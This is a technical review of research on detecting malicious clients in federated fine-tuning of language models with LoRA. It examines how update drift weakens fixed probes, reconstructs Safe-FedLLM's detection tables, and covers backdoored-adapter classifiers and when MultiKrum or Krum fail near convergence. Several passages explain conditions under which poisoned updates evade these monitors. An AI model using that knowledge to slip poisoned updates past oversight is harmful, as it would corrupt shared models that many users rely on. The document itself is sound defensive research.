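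Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, used the low-rank result to build a detector called FedRR. The server fits a principal subspace to updates from an initial period assumed to be free of attacks, then scores each later update by the length of its component outside that subspace. Azam and colleagues' finding doesn't guarantee that a subspace fitted to early rounds will contain later updates. For example, a benign update of length 1 that has turned 30° out of the subspace has a score of 0.5.

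FedRR has some protection against this problem because it ranks the clients' scores against each other, and the ranks stay the same if drift raises every score by the same amount. This protection depends on clients drifting together, which is plausible under Xie and colleagues' assumption that all clients have identically distributed data. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is a very different setting from fine-tuning a language model on varied private conversations.

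### Update lengths over a training run

Privacy research has produced the longest records of federated updates, but they cover only length. In differentially private training, each update longer than a limit $C$ is shortened to that limit, a step called clipping, and the server adds noise in proportion to $C$. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, let the limit follow a chosen quantile $\gamma$ of the update lengths:

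$$C^{(t+1)} = C^{(t)} \exp\big(-0.2\,(b^{(t)} - \gamma)\big)$$

Here $b^{(t)}$ is the share of updates in round $t$ that are no longer than the limit $C^{(t)}$. The limit rises if too few updates fit under it. To track the median update length, $\gamma$ is set to 0.5.

Andrew and colleagues tracked five quantiles on six tasks, with 100 clients per round and runs of 1,200 to 4,000 rounds. They report the lowest value of the 0.1 quantile and the highest value of the 0.9 quantile in each run. When the task was predicting text from Shakespeare's plays, these were 0.25 and 3.6, a factor of 14. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs, they were 0.75 and 2.2, a factor of about 3. But these ranges combine differences between clients with changes over rounds, so an unchanging distribution with a wide spread could produce the same figures.

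The method also does not measure the start of a run, when an operator would train a fixed detector. Every estimate started at 0.1, and Andrew and colleagues discarded the values from before the estimate reached the level of the real updates. The formula raises the estimate of the 0.1 quantile by at most 2% per round, so on CIFAR-100 it needed at least 100 rounds to reach 0.75. That is as long as the whole run in which Tao and colleagues tested LoRA-Probe.

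In these experiments, the best fixed limit matched clipping to the median almost exactly on five of the six tasks and did better on the sixth, scoring 56.1 against 51.5. This suggests that update lengths did not change enough to make a fixed limit useless. However, Andrew and colleagues chose the best fixed limit in hindsight. Small errors also matter less in clipping than in detection, because a slightly wrong limit shortens some updates too much, while a slightly wrong detection threshold can exclude honest clients altogether.

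*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes language models trained for Google's Gboard phone keyboard, a deployed system. The estimated median length of client updates rose and then stabilized, and the developers could fix the clipping limit at 5. Part of the rise must come from the estimator's low starting value, so it is weak evidence that the updates themselves grew. For one German next-word model, adaptive clipping failed completely and training made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. The Gboard results suggest that update lengths can settle in a real federation, but they don't cover LoRA adapters or the direction of updates.

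Later privacy methods generally assume that lengths keep changing. *Adap DP-FL* (2022) reports that gradient lengths vary across clients and rounds. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets each round's length limit to the median length from the previous round. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) has every client choose a new limit for each layer in each round, and tests this on a regression task. This work matters for detectors that use a length threshold but has little bearing on LoRA-Probe, which ignores length.

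### What comparisons between clients show about A and B

Most measurements of federated LoRA compare clients with each other. In *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on three clients for RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The learned $A$ matrices were more similar across clients than the $B$ matrices, and the similarity of $B$ fell as the clients' data became less alike. They concluded that $A$ learns general knowledge and $B$ learns client-specific knowledge. Their method, FedSA-LoRA, therefore shares only $A$ and leaves $B$ on the client, so the server never receives the input that LoRA-Probe needs.

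A simpler explanation for the high similarity of $A$ is the clients' common starting point, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) also found that this similarity depends on the seed in Llama 2 7B.

In *What Should Federated LoRA Share?*, Du, He and Feng (2026) repeated the RTE comparison with RoBERTa-base, three clients and 200 local training steps. They measured the overlap between the subspaces spanned by two matrices, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap of the clients' $A$ matrices was 1.000 with a common start and 0.011 with independent starts, which is almost exactly the value expected by chance. In both cases $A$ stayed close to where it began.

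Du and colleagues' results for $B$ support LoRA-Probe's requirement of a fixed seed, because a linear probe relies on the matrices being similar entry by entry. When they compared the matrices this way, the cosine similarity was 0.22 if the clients shared a seed and about zero if they didn't. The subspaces of $B$ overlapped by roughly 0.18 to 0.20 in both cases.

Du and colleagues' second experiment suggests that $A$ can move noticeably in practice. They trained GPT-2 clients for 200 steps on sentences about films or products, with either sentiment or tense as the task. Clients with the same starting $A$ ended with an overlap of 0.94 when both domain and task matched, and 0.82 when neither did. An overlap of 0.82 corresponds to a typical angle of about 25°, so at least one client's $A$ must have turned by about 12°.

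The optimizer may explain the difference. The RoBERTa clients used plain gradient descent, under which $A$ moves little while $B$ is close to zero. The GPT-2 clients used AdamW, whose steps stay large even when the gradient is small. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

The GPT-2 figures allow a rough estimate for a long federated run. With a learning rate of 0.0003, 200 steps can move an entry by about 0.06. A hundred rounds of ten steps at Tao and colleagues' rate of 0.00005 can move it by up to 0.05, or less once the rate decays. A turn of around ten degrees is therefore conceivable if clients push $A$ in the same direction. They may not, since the changes in $A$ in the RoBERTa experiment were only weakly aligned across clients, and averaging would cancel much of this movement. Du and colleagues did no averaging in either experiment.

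### Federated LoRA runs with several rounds

In *Subspace-Constrained Federated Learning with Low-Rank Adaptation*, Senarath, Asif and Muralitharan (2026) merged adapters over 20 rounds. Ten clients with unequal data trained rank-8 adapters on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. With ordinary averaging, the mean cosine similarity between two clients' adapters was 0.88 (an angle of about 28°) for RoBERTa-large and 0.94 (about 19°) for SmolLM-360M, a small language model.

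The figures describe client drift, not update drift. They may also overstate the agreement, because Senarath and colleagues compared each client's whole product $BA$, so any non-zero adapter that the clients shared at the start counts as similarity. The RoBERTa model had also hardly learned anything. Its final loss was 1.3825, while guessing among four endings would give about 1.386, so the run offers little information about updates near convergence.

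*Flow of Knowledge* (2025), a study of federated LoRA in healthcare, claims that update directions vary less in later rounds because clients start from a more consistent model, but its plot of three clients' updates covers only the first round. Even if the claim is right, it concerns client drift, which is how much updates differ between clients, rather than how they change between rounds.

Two other methods treat changes in the adapters' subspaces as a problem to solve. *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) aligns the clients' adapters before the server averages them, because clients can return factors in mismatched subspaces in the same round. *Dysco* (2026) chooses new subspaces every round to follow what it calls representation drift (changes in the features the model computes from its inputs). That design assumes the features change enough to matter, but the assumption is not a measurement of how much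 the updates change direction.

### From an angle to a detection error

A detector's performance depends on the direction in which an update turns as well as the size of the turn, so even a complete record of angles would not determine it. For example, suppose a linear probe has a weight vector of length 1, and a benign update, also of length 1, scores −0.1 against a threshold of 0. Turning the update about 6° straight toward the weight vector brings it to the threshold, but turning it almost 90° parallel to the boundary leaves its score at −0.1.

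Random drift would usually weaken a probe's scores without reversing them. After 90 random turns of 10°, an update retains about a quarter of its original direction, and the rest is mostly unrelated to the probe's weights. With 32,768 entries in $B$, that unrelated part shifts the score by only about 0.005 either way. A malicious update's score would fall from 0.1 to about 0.025, and a benign one's would rise from −0.1 to about −0.025. With a positive threshold, such as 0.05, the probe would miss the attack but raise no extra false alarms. Steady drift toward the malicious side of the boundary would instead cause false alarms.

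The measurements of norms, angles and subspaces in this literature come almost entirely from honest clients, so they cannot be used to estimate how the gap between benign and malicious updates changes between rounds. An experiment would need labelled updates from both honest and malicious clients to connect drift with detection errors.

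## A direct test: a classifier trained on the first ten rounds and used for a hundred

A simulation can supply labelled updates because the experimenter decides which clients are malicious. Safe-FedLLM, by Tao and colleagues, tested LoRA-Probe in such a simulation over a hundred rounds, and the probe's precision fell steadily. This is the most direct evidence that update drift harms a fixed detector of LoRA updates, but it is only one plot for one model and one pair of datasets. The more detailed detection figures in the study probably cover only 20 rounds.

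### The simulated federation

The federation had ten clients with 500 training examples each. In each of the 100 rounds, the server drew three clients at random, and each of them trained a rank-8 adapter for ten steps. Tao and colleagues used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Benign clients held real conversations between people and chatbots, taken from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients held harmful examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, or MaliciousGen, an automatically generated set. Pairing each benign source with each malicious one gave four combinations. The number of malicious clients ranged from two to five.

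The malicious clients trained on harmful data using the normal procedure. They did not alter their updates or try to evade detection, so if the detector became less reliable during a run, the cause was the training itself and not an attacker who adapted.

### How LoRA-Probe scores an update

A client starts the round with a matrix $B_0$ and has $B_t$ after $t$ local steps. LoRA-Probe takes the difference $B_t - B_0$ for every adapted matrix in the first transformer layer, flattens the differences and joins them into one long vector $x$. For Llama 3.1 8B with adapters on the query and value projections, $x$ has 40,960 entries. The probe divides $x$ by its length and applies logistic regression:

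$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

The weights $a$ and the bias $c$ come from training, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability that the update is malicious. The probe flags the update if $s$ is at least 0.8.

A score of 0.8 means odds of four to one, so the probe flags an update when $a^\top \tilde{x} + c$ reaches $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Since $\tilde{x}$ has length 1, this is a condition on the angle $\varphi$ between the update and the weight vector:

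$$\cos \varphi \ge \frac{1.39 - c}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

LoRA-Probe therefore flags every update that lies within a fixed angle of a fixed direction.

Tao and colleagues call $B_0$ the initialization, which could mean either the matrix at the start of the whole run or the matrix that the client has just received. The second is most likely, because their index $t$ counts the steps within a round. If the vector were measured from the start of the run, by round 80 it would consist mostly of the adapter that all clients share, and honest and malicious clients would look almost alike.

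Tao and colleagues trained the probe on updates from the first ten rounds of a simulation with the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of local steps as the real run. Half of the simulated clients were malicious. The simulation left out the first 4,000 examples of each benign dataset and the first 2,500 of each malicious one, the most that clients could hold in the detection experiments (eight benign clients or five malicious ones, with 500 examples each). The probe's training data therefore excluded the clients' examples but came from the same datasets, so the results don't show how well the probe would detect an unfamiliar kind of harmful data.

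The probe's training set was probably small for so many features. If the simulation also drew three clients per round and used every local step, ten rounds gave 300 vectors from 30 client updates to train a classifier with 40,961 parameters. Many boundaries can separate so few points perfectly, and the training data do not determine which will still work in round 80.

Two detectors apply the probe to the adapter that clients are training. The client-level detector scores only the change after the tenth step, which gives one decision per client per round. The step-level detector scores the change after every step, which gives ten. It needs the nine intermediate vectors, but in ordinary federated averaging clients upload only their final parameters. Sending these vectors would add about 11% to the upload, and the server would have to trust a possibly hostile client to report them correctly.

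### Precision over a hundred rounds

Tao and colleagues plotted the precision of the step-level and client-level detectors for Llama 3.1 8B with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat, when three of the ten clients were malicious. Both detectors' precision declined steadily as the number of rounds increased. Tao and colleagues describe this trend in words but do not list values by round. They attribute it to the progressive drift of LoRA updates as the global model changes.

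The share of malicious clients stayed at 30% for the whole run, so a change in that share can't explain the decline. Only random variation in the sampling could have changed the mix.

But chance has a large effect in a federation this small. With three updates per round, the client-level precision of a single round can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1, so a steady curve requires pooling several rounds. Ten rounds contain 30 updates, of which nine are malicious on average. If the detector catches all nine, one false alarm gives a precision of 90% and three give 75%, so two more false alarms in ten rounds would look like a substantial decline. The step-level detector makes ten times as many decisions, but it makes them on successive snapshots of the same training, so they add much less than ten times as much independent information.

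The method of pooling also affects how steep the curve looks. For example, if precision were 90% over the first 50 rounds and 70% over the next 50, with equally many flags in both halves, a cumulative curve would end at 80% and understate how bad the detector had become. Tao and colleagues do not explain how they pooled the rounds or mention repeating the run with different random draws. Two detectors show the same trend, which is some reassurance, but they are not independent because both use the same probe.

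### False alarms and missed attacks behind the same precision

The formula for precision can be rearranged to show what a falling curve reveals. With $\pi$ for the share of malicious updates,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\dfrac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}}$$

For a given $\pi$, precision depends only on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, so doubling the false positive rate lowers precision as much as halving the true positive rate. The table below applies the formula to a 100-round run with three updates per round and 30% malicious clients, which gives 90 malicious and 210 benign updates on average. The rates are illustrative.

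| Malicious updates caught | Benign updates flagged | Precision | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 85% | 0 | 16 |
| 100% | 15% | 74% | 0 | 32 |
| 100% | 30% | 59% | 0 | 63 |
| 50% | 7.5% | 74% | 45 | 16 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 59% | 68 | 16 |
| 50% | 3.75% | 85% | 45 | 8 |

A precision of 59% could mean that the detector still stops every attack but wrongly flags 63 honest updates, or that it lets three quarters of the attacks through. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms in the first case but let even more attacks through in the second. The last row shows that precision can also stay flat while detection gets worse. If both rates halve, precision stays at 85% while half the attacks go undetected.

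Random drift mainly weakens a probe's scores, which would not by itself explain a steady fall in precision. If the bias is zero, every score moves toward 0.5, which is below the threshold. Borderline false alarms would probably fall below the threshold before the clearest attacks did, so precision might rise at first.

A large bias leads to a different result. Benign and malicious updates probably share a large component, since both come from training the same model to answer questions. Suppose this component contributes −2 to $a^\top \tilde{x}$, and training has set $c$ to 2 to compensate. If the component later changes direction and contributes only −0.5, the log-odds of every update rise by 1.5. A benign update that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.82 and triggers a false alarm, while malicious updates stay above the threshold. Precision falls, as in the experiment. In this case, a higher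 threshold would fully restore it. The published precision curve doesn't show whether something like this happened in the Safe-FedLLM runs.

### The detection table and the rounds it covers

Tao and colleagues do report true and false positive rates for Llama 3.1 8B, for all four data pairs and all shares of malicious clients, but as a single figure for each setting. The percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the counts behind them. For the client-level detector with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat, the smallest counts that fit are these:

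| Malicious clients | Malicious updates caught | Benign updates flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 46 | 13.04% | 70.00% |
| 3 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 40 | 7.50% | 86.96% |
| 4 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 3 of 35 | 8.57% | 89.29% |
| 5 of 10 | 31 of 31 | 4 of 29 | 13.79% | 88.57% |

Every row adds up to 60 updates, which is what 20 rounds with three clients each would produce. The other three data pairs fit the same totals and the same split between malicious and benign updates, so the runs probably shared one sequence of random client draws. The figures for the step-level detector fit 600 decisions, ten per update, except for one false positive rate of 15.86%. The precision in the same row implies 14.86%, so this looks like a typing error.

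A complete run has 300 updates. The published percentages could come from all 300 only if each of the four malicious totals and each of the sixteen false-alarm counts were a multiple of five, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The table most likely covers rounds 1 to 20, since the counts fit 20 rounds and the step-level and client-level defences stop revising their verdicts on clients after round 20. This is an inference, and the same counts would fit any other 20 rounds, such as every fifth round.

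If the inference is right, the table contains no evidence about detection in rounds 21 to 100. This also applies to the shadow branch, a second adapter that clients train only for the detector. Its near-perfect rates are consistent with the same 600 decisions, so they would show only that it works well early in a run.

The table is still useful as a baseline. Over all sixteen settings, the client-level detector caught all 360 malicious updates and flagged 54 of the 600 benign ones, a false positive rate of 9%. On the natural reading, half of these rounds are from the same stage of training as the probe's own examples, so these false alarms occurred before most of the drift could. False alarms were more common when benign clients held LMSYS-Chat conversations (34 of 300) than when they held WildChat conversations (20 of 300).

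Comparisons between individual settings are much less reliable. A rate of 3 in 40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%, even if the updates are treated as independent. But the 40 updates come from seven benign clients, and all three false alarms could have come from the same client.

Precision fell from 87% with three malicious clients to 70% with two, partly because malicious updates were rarer. If the detector had flagged 7.5% of the benign updates, as it did with three malicious clients, its precision with two would have been about 80%. Rarity therefore accounts for roughly 7 points of the gap, and additional false alarms account for the other 10. An operator who compares precision between two stages of a run should make the same correction if the mix of sampled clients differs.

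### The claim of stable coverage

Tao and colleagues justify the probe's short training period by stating that LoRA updates reach "stable distribution coverage" in early rounds. But elsewhere they state that the distribution of updates drifts systematically during training. If the first ten rounds covered the range of updates in the whole run, a probe trained on them should not become less precise later.

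Both statements can be true if "coverage" refers only to the variety of updates within the early rounds. By round 10 the probe's training data includes updates from most of the clients and many random batches, so examples from rounds 8 to 10 may add little beyond rounds 1 to 7. But a slow turn in a constant direction is hard to notice over ten rounds and can be large after a hundred.

Neither statement is supported by a measurement. A simple test would be to train one probe on rounds 1 to 5 and evaluate it on rounds 6 to 10 and rounds 91 to 100. If its performance held up on rounds 6 to 10 but dropped on rounds 91 to 100, the early rounds would be similar to each other but unrepresentative of the run. A second probe, trained on examples from the whole run, would show whether the problem is the choice of training rounds. If it also did badly on late updates, first-layer changes in $B$ would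 no longer contain enough information for any linear classifier with fixed weights.

### Learning-rate decay, model change and repeated data

Tao and colleagues let the learning rate and the global model change together, so we can't tell from their runs how much each contributes to drift. An experiment with a constant learning rate would isolate the effect of the global model. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, the server could send out the same adapter every round while the rate decays. The shadow branch doesn't separate the two causes either, because its learning rate is constant and it doesn't depend on the global model.

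The small datasets may also have contributed. A client joins 30 of the 100 rounds on average and so takes about 300 steps. If a batch contained 16 examples, the client would go through its 500 examples almost ten times over the full run, but only about once in the first ten rounds, which supply the probe's training examples. Late updates would then come largely from examples the model had already learned from several times, and what remains to be learned from them could look quite different. A federation with large local datasets might see less of this effect over a hundred rounds, although it could run for many more.

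The detectors can also influence the drift that affects them. If the server used each detector's outputs to weight the clients, the step-level and client-level curves come from two different global models. A false alarm or a missed attack would then change the model from which all clients start the next round.

### Dependence on the seed and the base model

Tao and colleagues list LoRA-Probe's need for a shared seed as a limitation and say it may be hard to guarantee in practice. A server that chooses the first adapter can meet this requirement for honest clients by training the probe with that adapter before the run. This is harder if clients initialize their own adapters, or if the run continues from an adapter whose original matrices nobody kept.

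The seed requirement is evidence that the probe is sensitive to $A$, but it doesn't show how sensitive, because a new seed replaces $A$ with an unrelated matrix, while a hundred rounds may rotate it by only a few degrees. Measuring detection rates with a mismatched seed, and with $A$ rotated by 5° or 10°, would show how much of the late decline the rotation could explain.

The probe also depends on the base model. Tao and colleagues warn that different architectures or checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) give different update patterns even with identical training data, so a new base model may require a new probe. Different architectures can also give vectors of different lengths. With adapters on the query and value projections, the first layer of Qwen2.5 7B gives a vector of 32,768 entries, which a probe with 40,960 weights can't take as input. Two checkpoints of the same architecture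 give vectors of equal length, but the error signals that reach the first layer differ. The global model in round 80 is in effect another checkpoint, so update drift and poor transfer between checkpoints may be the same problem to different degrees.

There is little evidence on detection for Qwen2.5 7B. Tao and colleagues report safety scores for it, but they give detection rates and precision curves only for Llama 3.1 8B. Scatter plots of first-layer updates show benign and malicious groups for both models, but the plots rely on linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. With tens of thousands of features and few examples, such a plot can exaggerate how well a classifier would separate new updates.

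### Classifiers of finished adapters

Researchers have also trained classifiers on the weights of finished LoRA adapters, the kind people share on public websites, often with excellent accuracy. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) looked for adapters with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. The team used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters to fit and calibrate a logistic regression for each of three base models. Each regression made no mistakes on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters for its model.

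Their features differ from LoRA-Probe's in a way that could help against drift. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five statistics of the product $BA$, including its overall size and how concentrated it is in one direction. These statistics do not depend on how the product is factored into $A$ and $B$, so reordering the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$ in the same way has no effect. However, overall size depends on how long an adapter has trained, which could be a disadvantage over many rounds.

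The choice of layer may matter too. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed a combined measure of separability for several layers and got 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. LoRA-Probe uses the first layer. The two studies' attacks and features differ too much to compare the results directly, but a probe on a later layer might separate clients better at the start of a run. It might also drift more, because the inputs to later layers change as the adapters below them learn.

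The test provides little evidence about later rounds, despite the perfect score, because the new adapters came from the same kinds of dataset and the same two attack types as the calibration adapters, with different seeds. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no test on adapters trained for longer or shorter than the calibration set, and they leave stronger distribution shifts to future work. They also found that the base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did, which is consistent with LoRA-Probe's poor transfer.

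The UK AI Security Institute varied the training recipe more widely. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) studied whether platforms could, without generating any images, identify adapters for producing child sexual abuse material. They trained only harmless adapters, on subjects such as birds, textures and faces of different ages. Their feature is the leading left singular vector of each update $BA$, which is the update's main output direction. On 957 adapters in seven categories, a logistic regression using this feature scored 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

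Africa and colleagues randomized the rank, learning rate and optimizer of each adapter. A classifier trained to recover these settings from the same features did no better than chance, so the main output direction seems to reflect the training subject much more than the settings. This is encouraging for a detector that must tolerate a changing learning rate. But the training and test sets contained the same mixture of settings, and every adapter was trained for 100 epochs, so the study did not test unseen settings or an unseen training length.

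Africa and colleagues did test a classifier on an unseen data source. The classifier, which separated birds from other subjects, scored 0.957 when its training set included both bird datasets. When they trained it on birds from only one dataset and tested it on the other, the score fell to 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which dataset they used for training. A moderate change in the data can thus reduce accuracy considerably, even when the classifier uses a feature that is insensitive to the training recipe.

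Testing on finished adapters also avoids the main difficulty of a federated run. A finished adapter contains the whole change from the original base model, while a client update contains ten training steps from a global model that changes every round. A closer test would save an adapter at many points during training, compute the change between neighbouring points, fit a classifier to the early changes, and apply it to the late ones.

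## Tests on full models: screening that fails as training converges

In most other experiments on detection in late rounds, clients train all the parameters of a model, usually a small image classifier. These experiments apply to adapters only by analogy. A full-model update doesn't depend on a pair of matrices that turn during the run, and an image classifier can fit its training labels almost perfectly, whereas a language model can never predict ordinary text with certainty. But the experiments address the same question of whether screening that works early still works once the global model has almost stopped improving.

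### The claim of late-stage failure

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that standard defences stop working as training converges, and they call this late-stage failure. In their formal definition, the failure state is one in which every client's update shrinks toward zero:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \lVert \Delta_k^{(t)} \rVert = 0 \quad \text{for every client } k$$

This defines the failure by its supposed cause, so a separate argument is needed to show that short updates lead to missed attacks. That argument rests on four assumptions: all updates shrink toward zero, honest updates become random noise with mean zero, malicious clients keep their updates about as short as honest ones to avoid detection, and the server has no clean data of its own.

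Che and colleagues tested the claim on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small convolutional network. Two of the ten clients were malicious and trained on images of dogs labelled as cats. The server used MultiKrum, a variant of Krum. Its protection weakened after about 20 of the 50 rounds, and over the next 30 rounds the attack success rate averaged 41.97%. Without a defence it averaged 47.12%, so by then MultiKrum was preventing only about a ninth of the successful misclassifications.

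Che and colleagues take the 41.97% attack success rate to mean that nearly half of the malicious updates evaded detection, but it can't be converted into a true positive rate for the detector. An attack success rate normally measures the share of test images from the attacked class that the global model puts in the attacker's chosen class. The comparison also includes no run without attackers, and a model with 61% overall accuracy would probably mistake some dogs for cats even without an attack.

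### How MultiKrum ranks updates

Krum keeps only the update with the lowest distance score, while MultiKrum averages several low-scoring ones. Blanchard and colleagues proposed selecting these one at a time, removing each from the list before choosing the next. They left open whether the server could safely compute the scores once and take the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that this simpler version is robust.

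MultiKrum keeps a fixed number of updates each round, so it has no threshold that could become outdated. If it keeps eight of ten, it excludes two even when no client is malicious. Che and colleagues don't state how many updates they kept. MultiKrum fails when honest updates rank worse than malicious ones and are excluded instead.

To see when this happens, suppose every honest update is a shared part plus random noise of length $r$, and a malicious update also has an offset of length $\delta$. In high dimensions the random parts are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance is about $2r^2$ between two honest updates and $2r^2 + \delta^2$ between an honest and a malicious one.

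| Case | Noise $r$ | Offset $\delta$ | Honest to honest | Honest to malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Everything ten times shorter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Offset shrinks faster than noise | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0204 | 1.02 |

The second and third cases both satisfy the definition of late-stage failure, but in the second, MultiKrum's ranking is the same as in the early round. Multiplying all updates by a factor $c$ multiplies every squared distance by $c^2$, which leaves their order unchanged, and it doesn't change cosine similarities. Small updates alone therefore cannot make either method fail. Detection depends on the size of the malicious signal relative to the spread of honest updates.

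Whether a ratio of 1.02 is enough to detect a malicious client depends on how many directions the noise spans. If the noise were independent across 60,000 parameters, squared distances between honest clients would vary by only about 0.6%, and a malicious client 2% further away would stand out. Real gradient noise is usually concentrated in far fewer directions. With 100 effective directions, squared distances would vary by about 14%, which would hide the malicious client.

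### Robustness guarantees near convergence

Bareilles and colleagues' measure of robustness has the same independence of scale. Let $F$ be the merged update and $\bar{x}_S$ the average over the set $S$ of honest clients. The robustness coefficient is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\lVert F - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the squared error that attackers cause, and the denominator is the spread of honest updates. If all updates shrink tenfold, both fall by a factor of 100, so the ratio stays the same. With ten clients, two attackers and eight kept updates, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas put MultiKrum's coefficient between 1.33 and 4.43 in both round 1 and round 50.

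This guarantee is less reassuring late in a run. A coefficient of 4.43 allows an error about 2.1 times the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. Early in training, honest updates share a strong common direction, so an error of that size may be tolerable. Near convergence, the honest average can become much smaller than the spread among honest updates, and the same relative error can then exceed the average itself.

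Blanchard and colleagues identified this problem in the original Krum analysis. Their guarantee for Krum requires

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical length of the noise in an honest client's estimate of it, and $\eta$ depends on the numbers of clients and attackers. With ten clients and two attackers, $\eta$ is exactly 6, so the noise must be shorter than a sixth of the gradient. As the model approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, batch noise need not vanish with it, and the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues note that attackers can exploit the noise there. Larger batches postpone the problem, since a batch four times as large halves the noise. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so Krum may still reject an unsophisticated attack after the guarantee lapses.

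Che and colleagues' derivation also depends on ratios. If honest updates are pure noise of length $L$ and a malicious client sends some other vector of length $L$, the expected squared distance between two honest updates is $2L^2$, the same as between an honest update and the malicious one. Krum therefore can't separate them by distance, whatever the value of $L$. The same would be true in round 1 if honest updates had no common direction then and the attacker matched their length.

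They make a similar argument about comparing each client's update with the average. Once honest updates are pure noise, they argue, honest and malicious clients alike have about a 50% chance of a negative cosine. However, the average includes the client's own update. If ten updates have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, with their average. A filter that rejects negative cosines would therefore pass nearly every client, so it would miss attacks and raise very few false alarms.

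The experiment does offer some evidence that the ratio itself changed. Che and colleagues plotted client updates with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane. Malicious updates stood apart from honest ones in round 5 but overlapped with them in round 45. Because t-SNE adapts its scale to the spacing of the points, shrinking all the updates by the same factor would not have produced the overlap. But t-SNE also distorts distances between groups, and plots from two rounds can't show when the change took place.

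### Whether updates vanish at all

The first assumption, that every client's update shrinks to zero, is doubtful when clients hold different data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients*, use a bound $\delta_i$ on the gap between a client's gradient and the global one:

$$\lVert \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w) \rVert < \delta_i$$

At the best global model, $\nabla F(w)$ is zero, but the bound still allows each client's gradient to have a length of up to $\delta_i$. Convergence requires the clients' gradients to average to zero, but the individual gradients need not be small.

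In a simple example, two clients train one parameter $w$, with losses $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0$. Ten gradient steps from there, with a learning rate of 0.1, take the first client to −0.65 and the second to 0.65. The server averages these and gets 0 again. The global model has converged, yet both clients will send updates of length 0.65 in every later round.

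A learning rate that decays to zero makes all updates vanish, but mostly through a common factor, which does not change the rankings. With a constant rate, batch noise can also keep updates from vanishing unless the model fits every training example. In Google's Gboard federation, the estimated median length of updates levelled off at a positive value. Che and colleagues do not plot update lengths, and they do not state their learning-rate schedule or how they divided CIFAR-10 among clients, so we don't know whether their run met the assumption.

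### Switching to a loss-weighted score

Che and colleagues' system, Secure-CHG, uses different defences early and late in training. In the early stage, the server rejects updates with a negative cosine similarity to the average. It then passes the rest to FL-Defender, an existing method that compares clients' last-layer gradients and keeps a running trust score for each client. Secure-CHG rejects every client whose score is in the lowest quarter. When all ten clients reach this filter, it rejects three, so with two attackers it rejects at least one honest client and its precision is at most 67%.

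The server switches to the late stage when the global loss stops falling quickly. It compares the latest improvement with the average over the previous five rounds, and switches if the latest is less than half the average or if the average is one millionth or less. After that, it switches back only if the loss rises by more than 0.1 in a single round. If the loss has been falling by 0.04 per round, one noisy round with a fall of 0.019 triggers the late stage. The switch depends only on the loss, not on whether the filters have weakened. Che and colleagues don't report when the switch happened in their runs.

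In the late stage the server drops the filters and relies on a score that combines gradients with loss. Each client reports its last-layer gradient and its hardness $h_k$, which is its training loss under the current global model. The server multiplies the two:

$$x_k = h_k \,\nabla_{\text{last}} L_k$$

If an honest and a malicious client both have gradients of length 0.1, but the honest client's loss is 0.1 and the malicious client's is 2, the loss-weighted gradients have lengths 0.01 and 0.2. Unlike multiplying both gradients by the same factor, this changes the malicious signal relative to the honest one, because the loss adds information that the update's geometry doesn't contain.

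The server then values any group $S$ of clients by how closely its average weighted vector matches the average $\alpha$ over all clients:

$$U(S) = \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} x_k - \alpha \Big\rVert^2$$

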